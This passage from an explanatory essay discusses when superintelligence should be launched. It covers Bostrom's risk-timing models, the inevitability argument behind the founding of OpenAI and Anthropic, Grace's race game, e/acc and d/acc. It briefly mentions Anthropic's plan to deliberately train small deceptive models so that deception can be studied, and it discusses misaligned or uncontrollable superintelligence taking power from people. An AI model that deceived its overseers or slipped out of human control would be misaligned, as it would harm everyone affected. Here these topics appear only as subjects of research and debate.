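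A fixed pause also can't be adjusted to what researchers learn during it. In another model, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows how risky the finished system is, and that researchers test it each time they reduce the risk by another fifth. A more dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. In the five-year scenario, these tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios they shorten the pause, because good results allow an earlier launch. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when a system fails.

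Treatments for ageing could also change the timing. If people expected to live much longer without superintelligence, they would lose less by waiting and could insist on a lower risk. Readers complained that Bostrom gave no probability for such a breakthrough and did not discuss cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but he noted that few people sign up for cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow.

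### The old, the sick and the poor

Some people have more reason to hurry than others. A healthy 20-year-old can wait 15 years for a safer launch much more easily than an 85-year-old can. People who are poor, ill or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from a successful launch.

Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, an idea called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this usually favours an earlier launch. People in poor countries, for example, have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

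The argument weakens on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that it is bad to die before about 70 but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people place less value on old age mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might end. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

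The case for helping the worse off assumes that they would receive the treatments. A reader objected that only billionaires might get them. If 3,000 people gained 1,360 years each and nobody else gained anything, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. A gain that small would justify almost no risk of extinction. Bostrom says his paper does not cover questions about who benefits, except those tied to the launch date. But the large gain in average life expectancy depends on nearly everyone getting the treatments.

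### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom's models treat the launch date as something a single decision-maker can set. He stresses that nobody has this control, and that an attempt to delay superintelligence could do more harm than good. Among the dangers he lists are that:

- a pause comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people less willing to pause when it would help;
- the work continues in secret or moves to less careful developers and less cooperative countries;
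- an exemption for national security shifts the work to the military, with less public oversight;
- hardware and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances in a sudden jump when the pause ends;
- enforcing the pause requires a powerful control apparatus that moves the world toward totalitarianism;
- a temporary pause becomes permanent.

One reader replied that many of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful one would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms. A stricter ban would prevent the sudden jump at the end, but it would need more enforcement and be more likely to last forever, and Bostrom worries about both. He prefers a pause by a developer that is already ahead, since it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. However, the rival may catch up before the developer has made the system safe.

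Another reader asked whether Bostrom's rule would tell each generation to wait a few more years, so that nobody ever launched. It would not, because the rule sets a fixed level of risk, and people would launch once research had reduced the risk to that level. Endless delay is more plausible for political reasons. Bostrom suggests that decision-makers might say "not today" each time the launch date arrived, especially if they were always healthy enough to prefer waiting.

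### Future people and the wish that the world go on

The strongest criticism is that Bostrom considers only people alive today. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this striking because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to future generations. Bostrom says clearly that he is leaving the impersonal view for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless advice that follows from the calculation. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this calculation first.

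Bostrom answered similar complaints in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks the implications of the person-affecting view are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible ethical view, though he would not endorse it as the whole truth about ethics. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Critics replied that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

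Even a modest concern for future people greatly lengthens the best wait. The reader who found the misprint asked how long people should wait if they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would do best for themselves by waiting eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that would leave them about 1,000 years and let them wait 11 years, reducing the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

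People alive today also care about more than their own survival. Jan Kulveit, who also criticized the successionists, pointed out that many want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom considered love for relatives, but assumed that the wish to give children more time roughly cancels out the wish to save parents. He admitted that the wish for the world to continue belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had "lamely" set aside.

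Love for parents cannot cancel out that wish. If humanity goes extinct, a parent who hopes to have great-grandchildren loses something that extra years for the living cannot replace. It is less clear how much most people care about this. In a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which one of Bostrom's defenders cited, people asked in the most direct way did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Häggström thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for 1,000 years of life, but he cites no survey.

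### Consent

In the surgery analogy, the patient consents to the operation and is the only person it can kill. A superintelligence could kill eight billion people, most of whom would not have been asked for their consent. Häggström believes requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which even he finds excessive. He would instead require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he accuses Bostrom of an elitist mindset for not mentioning consent.

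Kulveit had similarly said that the analysis seemed to leave the decision to a planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient can use an analysis of the risks to make a choice, whoever has the right to decide. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But he added that the decision will probably not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process. If so, his results may mostly inform people who have no mandate to take the risk.

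Häggström says the thought of policymakers using the paper gives him nightmares, and he worries that it will encourage Dario Amodei to press ahead. Bostrom wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When Kulveit predicted that people would still quote it as a general case for acceleration, Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

### What the 97% figure means

In a footnote, Bostrom explains that the risk in his models can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A reader used this to argue that if a 97% chance of killing everyone is acceptable, so is killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% very long lives. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, even though it is arguably less bad, since the survivors could have descendants.

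Bostrom replied that the simple model is meant to show only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years. He added that killing a random part of the population may be wrong for reasons that do not apply to letting technology advance, and that such killing would leave people with very unequal lives. But he lists the 97% figure in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk" and writes in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", so readers had some reason to take the models as advice.

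Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. The simplest model does not imply this for a 1,400-year life, which justifies the gamble only if the chance of success is above about 3%. But the required chance shrinks as the possible life gets longer, and for a life of a million years it is 0.004%. The model therefore needs some limit on how much extra years can count, which is one reason to prefer Bostrom's later models.

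The simple model also assumes that instant death is the worst outcome. Critics mentioned a worse one, permanent servitude under whoever controlled the superintelligence, and including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk. However, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the acceptable risk of misalignment could be higher than that of extinction.

*Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported Bostrom's view that advanced AI could eventually raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years. People would live that long on average if their risk of dying stayed at about 0.07–0.08% a year, close to a healthy young adult's today, instead of rising with age. The figures are not evidence that medicine can achieve this. Bostrom had earlier told a reader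 that he chose 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy could rise even if AI risk were quite high.

### What the two calculations would have people work on

On the impersonal view, people should put nearly all their effort into reducing existential risk, and should accept long delays if these make a launch safer. On the person-affecting view, they should also develop treatments for ageing, which would reduce the harm of waiting. If Bostrom is right that a burst of progress follows once a system is ready, governments and companies should prepare to pause then, with good tests and some agreement to act on the results.

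Faster safety research is valuable on both views. With a starting risk of 50%, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 lets people launch after 4.8 years instead of 9.5, at a risk of 4.6% instead of 19%. In Bostrom's model, this would raise the life expectancy of people alive today from about 900 years to about 1,190. Developing AI capabilities faster can also help people alive today, by letting them reach a cure in time, but on the impersonal view it is worth even a small added risk of extinction only if it protects humanity from some greater danger.

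## Building it because someone else will: the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

In Bostrom's models, one decision-maker sets the launch date. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic assumed instead that nobody could keep everyone else from building a superintelligence. Vinge and Kurzweil had believed the same, but the founders made it a reason to start a company. Both companies have justified building a technology they consider dangerous partly by the inevitability argument, that someone will build superintelligence whatever one does and so refusing to take part achieves nothing.

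### Altman's reasoning in 2015

In early 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the startup investment firm Y Combinator, wrote a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, in which he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He did not expect it to be malicious, but thought it might wipe people out in pursuit of some other goal, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. He thought it was probably decades away but very likely to come eventually.

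In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called for regulation by every government, which would ideally slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". Companies would show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, they might have to work on computers cut off from any network and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. The first superhuman machine would watch for others but otherwise leave the world alone, making it a far weaker guardian than Goertzel's nanny. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement this. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario", meaning Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

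In an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, Altman suggested something neither post had proposed, that people who feared superhuman AI should build it. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the researchers would earn startup-like pay if the project worked. Musk answered that it was "Probably worth a conversation", and they launched OpenAI that December.

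Altman gave no argument for "almost definitely not". He also needed to assume that whoever built the machine first could make it safer or decide what it was for, since otherwise it would not matter who came first. In his first post he had written that it might not be possible to survive superhuman AI.

The founders planned to spread the technology widely so that nobody would have a monopoly. Altman said that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor, just as the good majority of people protects everyone from Dr. Evil. The blogger Scott Alexander objected within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a cheap nuclear device that explodes unless its maker builds it exactly right, and an elite that prevents a monopoly by sending the instructions to every household. He also complained that people on both sides were discussing who would "use" a superintelligence as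 if it were a microwave, when it makes little difference whether one company or a thousand have a machine that nobody can control.

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever partly conceded the point in an email the next month. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in its name meant everyone should share the benefits.

The founders also had to trust each other. In September 2017 co-founders Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the company structure under negotiation could give him absolute control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and saw no sense in a structure that would let Musk create one instead. They asked Altman whether AGI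 was truly his main motivation, and admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their own decisions. Musk replied that he would stop funding them unless they committed to stay. According to Fortune (2024), he had also insisted that OpenAI raise "billions" of dollars to stay relevant next to Google. He later started a competitor, xAI.

### Why influence seemed to require a frontier model

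In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. Working at the cutting edge is expensive, and in a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) recalled that its founders had known they would need a lot of money and had at first expected to raise it from donations.

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Their team had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Some of them had worked out scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power. This work made them expect very rapid progress.

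Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a scientific reason for working with the largest models. Some of the worst problems might arise only in systems close to human level and would be hard to study without them. Some safety methods work only on capable models. One of these is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic also expects that if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models will provide convincing evidence.

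The two companies' reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Someone will build superintelligence, whatever any one group decides.
2. The danger depends on how people build it, so a careful builder can lower the risk.
3. Only a builder at the frontier can do the most important safety research and influence other companies and governments.
4. People who worry about superintelligence should therefore build AI at the frontier.

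In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI, Claude, to behave, the company calls its work "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

The first step can mean that someone will eventually build superintelligence even if the most able researchers refuse to, or that their refusal would barely delay it. The argument needs the second meaning. If refusing would delay superintelligence by ten years, it would achieve a great deal, even if someone built it in the end.

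### Amodei's race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the second step by arguing that the chance of disaster depends on choices, such as how carefully a company trains a model and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison between building AI and rolling dice, which would make the chance fixed.

A careful company could make no difference if its rivals were careless. Amodei's answer is the "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others to match them. He says this does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they compete with it for staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after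 a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This is plausible, since a small number of researchers can choose among a few employers. But it works best for practices that researchers care about and that are a small burden on a company compared with losing those researchers. It's a weak reason for a company to give up its lead.

There is some evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's lead. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties more capable models to stronger safeguards, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. But governments were asking for such policies during the same months, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example contributed.

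### The Gentle Singularity

By June 2025 Altman no longer discussed whether anyone could stop superintelligence. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. Researchers were using AI to find better ways to build AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". If they could do a decade's research in a year or a month, he wrote, progress would obviously be very different. Income from AI was also paying for more data centres, and robots might eventually build other robots.

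Altman expected all this to feel manageable. An exponential curve looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, so people would get used to each advance before the next arrived. In the 2030s they would still love their families and swim in lakes. His singularity lacks much of the unpredictability that Vinge thought defined it. Smooth progress could also still lead somewhere terrible, because the shape of the curve does not determine the machines' goals.

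Altman's plan was to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. That order deals with Alexander's old objection only if companies finish the first step before starting the second. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused Altman of trying to persuade people that everything would be fine when, by default, it clearly would not be. Altman himself had written in 2015 that a good outcome was possible but not the default.

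### Mechanize's case that the future is already written

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, has published a much fuller defence of the first step. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can delay its arrival at the bottom but can't prevent it.

Barnett and his co-founders offer two kinds of evidence. First, inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium, and in 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Second, isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés reached the Aztecs, they had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and professional armies,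 although their civilization had developed separately from Spain's for over 10,000 years. Barnett and his co-founders think AI follows the same pattern. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

They also answer the usual counterexamples. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job for about the same price. Nuclear weapons are a better test because they have no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning is a real exception, but it would take decades to give a country any advantage. AI would bring a large advantage quickly, so they expect any country that gives it up to fall far behind.

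The cases of simultaneous discovery show that one inventor's refusal seldom matters much. If Bell had stayed at home that day, people would still have had the telephone. But these cases show much less about what happens when governments try to stop every inventor, because nobody was trying to stop Bell or Hall. The nuclear example is also weaker than it looks, because eighty years after the first bomb, nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many others that could build them have chosen not to.

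More important, the three founders accept that people can delay a technology, since their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which would be pointless if the date were fixed. Anyone who thinks safety research needs more time can therefore accept their account of history and still want to put up barriers. The founders want to hurry because they think full automation would bring cures and great wealth. The blogger keller, who also believes that technology largely shapes society, complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that the essay gives this claim only a paragraph and a half, with no evidence. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago rejects the founders' determinism and argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first, as Vinge had hoped they would with intelligence amplification.

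### Grace's list of technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, had already answered much of this argument. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, noticed that people who feared AI would spend years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismiss slowing AI down as too ambitious. She listed valuable technologies that people had developed much more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics:

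- US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- Many countries avoid genetically altering humans, without an explicit agreement and despite the possible advantage over their rivals. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.
- Nuclear power, geoengineering and genetically modified food have all made slower progress than they might have.

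Economic forces can also be weak when nobody is resisting them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of people a year in the United States alone.

These examples show that people do not always develop a valuable technology as fast as they can. But they do not refute Mechanize's narrower claim about technologies that bring a quick and overwhelming advantage, since no country could have dominated others with a strep vaccine. Grace's better reply is that an uncontrollable superintelligence gives its makers no advantage. If it would kill everyone, including them, they have no more reason to want it than to want a machine that only hurts its user.

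She makes the point with a simple game. Each of two players can build or hold back. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then adds a chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs each player ten units. The average results are:

| Chance of destruction | Both build | Only one builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (an arms race) | −1 each | Builder +9, other −10 | 0 each |
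| 50% | −6 each | Builder −1, other −10 | 0 each |
| 100% (a "suicide race") | −11 each | Builder −11, other −10 | 0 each |

In the arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does, while in the suicide race each does better by holding back. At 50%, each player's best choice is to match the other.

The best choice depends on d, the chance of destruction. A player who builds alone gets 9 − 20d on average, which is below zero once d is above 45%. If the rival is already building, joining in gets −1 − 10d on average and holding back gets −10, so joining is better until d reaches 90%.

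Grace made these numbers up, and extinction would be a loss far greater than ten times the cost of building AI. If that loss is set at 100 units, a player should not build alone once the risk is above about 8%. But the 90% limit does not change, because a rival who builds anyway exposes both players to the same risk. The inevitability argument is most persuasive here, because someone who is certain that Google will go ahead can have a reason to join at a risk that would make starting the race absurd. Yet persuading Google not to build would be worth far more than joining it, since both players do best when neither builds.

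### Does each careful builder speed up the race?

In the game, a second builder adds no danger. In practice, a new company can attract investment, make its rivals hurry, and train researchers who then found more companies. The founders of OpenAI wanted an alternative to Google. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic, and one of OpenAI's founders started xAI, with each new company adding to the competition.

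Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for a leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but thinks its record supports the strategy overall. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he also reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, including at Anthropic.

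It is hard to say how much later superintelligence would arrive without these companies. Google already had far more money and researchers than OpenAI in 2015, and growing computing power would have made large language models possible sooner or later. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic had begun to offer Claude by the following March. Anthropic's restraint therefore made little difference to when the public got such a system. But OpenAI, which released its system first, also had founders who meant it to be more careful than other developers.

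Altman has argued that moving early can be safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he preferred AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. An early start would leave less unused computing power to cause the kind of sudden jump that Bostrom fears after a pause, and would allow more time to learn from each system. The argument is weaker if the companies themselves increase the number of chips, and two years later Altman described AI income paying for ever more data centres.

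Bostrom's way of counting can be used to estimate how much a careful builder must reduce risk to make up for speeding up development. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year and a new company brings superintelligence two years closer, the risk at launch will be higher by a factor of 1/0.9², or about 1.23. The company must then cut that risk by 19% in other ways to offset the increase. Nobody has measured either the speed-up or the benefit, so Amodei's claim that Anthropic reduces the overall risk remains a judgement.

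Grace gives an example in which even a player who cares about winning should not race. The rival works only on capability. The player has an even chance of being first if it does the same and no chance if it works only on safety, but half the value of its safety work passes to the rival. With Grace's other numbers, including a 7% chance that unaligned AI causes doom, the player should work only on safety and let the rival win, because a rival halfway to full safety is better than an even chance of winning with no safety. She warns that the model is crude and that different numbers can reverse the result. Anthropic could also reply that useful safety research requires frontier models, so nobody can work only on safety.

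She is also sceptical about the value of having good people in the room. If a superintelligence would act on its own unacceptable values, the feelings of the person who switches it on matter little. Even so, she would "pay a lot to be in the room to try".

A careful builder must also stay careful, and OpenAI's record gives some reason for doubt. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit. A mission statement is weak evidence of how a company behaves, but a company that needs billions to stay at the frontier does have to satisfy its investors. As a safeguard against a race, OpenAI's Charter said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A typical trigger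 would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and a company that considers itself the careful one will seldom conclude that a rival deserves its help.

In January 2026, Amodei described the coming of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". Quartz took his essay to mean that the prize is too great for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow it down. If that is right, it applies to Anthropic too, and the second step of the argument is doubtful.

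### What the companies chose to work on

Under this argument, building frontier models comes first because the rest of the plan depends on having them. In 2023 Anthropic's alignment research included interpretability (working out what a neural network is computing) and scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise systems too capable for them to check alone. Anthropic also planned to deliberately train small models to be deceptive, so that researchers could study deception before it appeared in a dangerous system. It generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, to avoid helping others go faster.

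*Core views on AI safety* also describes when Anthropic should change course. If alignment turns out to be easy, the company can concentrate on misuse and social disruption. If it is hard but possible, the company should find safe methods and spread them. If it is practically impossible, Anthropic's job is to prove this and help the world stop building dangerous AI. But Anthropic acknowledges that the worst case might look like the best one until someone has built a very powerful system. A company that waits for clear evidence before calling for a halt may therefore get that evidence too late.

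Both companies have preferred regulating AI development to halting it. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international agency to oversee the most powerful systems, with lighter rules for the rest. OpenAI's 2026 *Public policy agenda* treats the safety of frontier models as a matter of national security and public safety. But if AI advances as quickly as the companies expect, laws may come too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of governments to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

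In November 2026, Amodei still considered a halt infeasible and undesirable. He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believed that people could build it safely and would benefit greatly from it. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But by then he was also asking the whole industry to slow down.

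## Effective accelerationism and its defensive variant

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, holds that people should develop technology faster, above all AI, and let markets steer it. Someone using the name Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The term "effective accelerationism" plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much of the research on AI safety. Altman and Amodei justified building AI partly by promising to be careful, but accelerationists think much of this caution does harm.

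In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a variant called d/acc, which would speed up the technologies that protect people.

### Does physics favour acceleration?

The movement's theory comes from a set of notes by its founders. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argue roughly as follows:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more of the energy and turn it into entropy, a measure of disorder. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
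2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work.
3. Life, evolution and intelligence are increasingly effective ways of capturing it.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to the useful ones.
5. People should help this process along instead of trying to slow it.

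Effective accelerationists call the end point the "technocapital singularity". They have no particular loyalty to biological life. Beff Jezos expects intelligence to need non-biological bodies to reach the stars, which brings him close to the successor view.

The second step goes beyond the physics. The theorem behind it compares a process with its own reverse. If a process produces an amount of entropy σ, measured in suitable units, then

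P(process) ÷ P(reverse) = e^σ.

A process that produces 10 units of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. A breaking cup produces far more, which is why broken cups never reassemble. But the formula does not show which of two different futures is more likely. A log in a dry shed would produce a lot of entropy if it burned, yet it can lie unburned for decades because nothing sets it alight.

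Even if the second step is true, it is a forecast and doesn't by itself justify the fifth step, which is advice. A reader of the notes illustrated this with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer, explaining that her death is the will of the universe and that her body will feed new life. His science may be correct, but it gives her no reason to want to die.

Entropy is also a strange goal. If the Sun collapsed into a black hole, its entropy would rise by a factor of about 10¹⁹, and nobody would call that progress. Beff Jezos and bayeslord avoid this result by changing the goal partway through their argument. They begin by saying that life turns free energy into entropy, but end by saying that civilization turns it into "utility". Their physics is about entropy, but their conclusion is attractive because it is about utility.

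Some defenders reply that opposing the universe is pointless because the universe will win, but then it will also win without their help.

Defenders can also say that they value intelligence and consciousness for their own sake, and use physics only to predict which societies will have more of both. This avoids deriving values from facts, but defenders then need a reason to expect conscious minds to outcompete unconscious ones. The founders claim that "zombie" intelligences, which feel nothing, would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. They offer no evidence for this, and bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years, apparently without consciousness.

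Effective accelerationists finally reply that a civilization that tries to stay as it is will eventually fail. This is a sensible argument against permanent stagnation and does not depend on thermodynamics, but it gives no basis for deciding which technologies to develop first.

### Can markets steer AI?

The case for markets is stronger. Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue that regulators see only part of a complicated system, use models too simple to predict it, and can be corrupt. They think variety works better because competition selects what succeeds, and they cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more.

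Suppose firms making up half of an industry double in size each year and the rest do not grow. The average growth factor is 1.5. A year later the growing firms make up two-thirds of the industry, and the average has risen to about 1.67. If all the firms had grown at the same rate, the average would have stayed the same.

But the theorem concerns whatever makes firms grow, which may not be good for people, as the history of the tobacco industry shows. And selection works by letting some firms fail while others survive. If a single failure could kill everyone, variety would add to the danger. With 100 independent developers, each with a 1% chance of causing such a failure, the chance that at least one does so is 63%.

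Defenders reply that markets make AI behave well, because customers stop buying products that misbehave. This does give companies an incentive to fix faults that customers can see and survive, but much less incentive to fix a fault that stays hidden until the system is powerful.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a much larger audience. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argues that growth has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he reasons, so only technology can sustain growth forever. He wants advances in intelligence and energy to reinforce each other until both are almost free. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates, while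 the rest goes to everyone else.

Andreessen gives humans a larger place in the future than e/acc's founders do. He expects an "intelligence takeoff", but insists that the machines "work for us" and imagines 50 billion people or more. He doesn't explain what would keep a superintelligence working for people. His account of trade, in which both sides benefit or there is no deal, also leaves out third parties. Most of the people an AI catastrophe could kill would be neither its developers nor their customers, and Nordhaus's 2% does not measure harm to them.

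Andreessen also writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Yudkowsky made the same argument from daily deaths in his youth, but without the accusation of murder. A regulator who makes a company test a drug also delays a cure for some patients, yet few people call that murder, because an unsafe drug would kill people too. Bostrom's 2026 model includes both the deaths caused by delaying AI and the deaths caused by unsafe AI.

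*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence, replies that the dying have better odds with brain preservation than with a rogue superintelligence, and that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure. The first reply will convince only someone who already thinks the danger is very high. The second is fair, but nobody has asked the sick whether they accept a delay either.

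### Its influence in 2026

E/acc has no formal membership, and many people share its policies without accepting its physics. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, by a self-described radical libertarian, describes e/acc as a continuation of what the extropians discussed, from nanotechnology to space settlement. Investors and AI companies may oppose regulation for simpler reasons. According to *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an encyclopedia entry on Andreessen's essay, the New York Times reported that a proposed minimum tax on billionaires contributed to his support for Donald Trump.

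Policy then moved in the accelerationists' direction. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025. That summer Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the White House pushed back, as Goertzel (2026) notes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. But Altman and Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's call, so accelerationists could no longer count on the heads of the largest AI companies to argue for speed.

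They may also be losing voters. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that Americans who voted against data centres in November wanted a pause on AI itself. He is an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, so he has an interest in reading the result that way. People can also oppose data centres because of their noise or their effect on electricity bills.

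### Buterin's alternative

Fortune (2023) described Buterin's 10,000-word essay *My techno-optimism* as a response to Andreessen. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but makes an exception for superintelligent AI, which he thinks could bring catastrophe or permanently take power away from people. The "d" in d/acc stands for several words, including defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) observes that the essay combines ideas that people often think are in tension, such as going faster and slowing down.

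"Differential" refers to an older idea, differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. The order in which technologies are invented can matter even if people will eventually invent them all.

Suppose a weapon will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in twenty, and that the weapon has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year without the defence. The risk over the ten-year gap is then about 10%. Bringing only the defence forward by five years cuts this to about 5%, while bringing both forward by five years leaves it at about 10%.

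An accelerationist could answer that if all technology moved twice as fast, the gap would also shrink to five years. Bostrom grants that speed helps with dangers that build up year by year, but it does not help in the same way with a danger that comes all at once, such as launching the first superintelligence. The risk then depends on how well people have prepared, and faster technology gives governments and other slow institutions less time to prepare.

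Buterin adds that defences should not concentrate power. In his 2025 update, *d/acc: one year later*, he compares the protection he wants to that of democratic Switzerland, or of Zomia, the Asian highlands where people long lived largely outside state control. He contrasts this with feudal lords in castles. Goertzel's nanny would not meet Buterin's condition, however well it protected people, because it would concentrate power.

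### Telling defence from attack

Some technologies are much easier to classify than others. Buterin saw progress by 2025 in the areas listed in the first, second, fourth and fifth rows below.

| Technology | How it protects people | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
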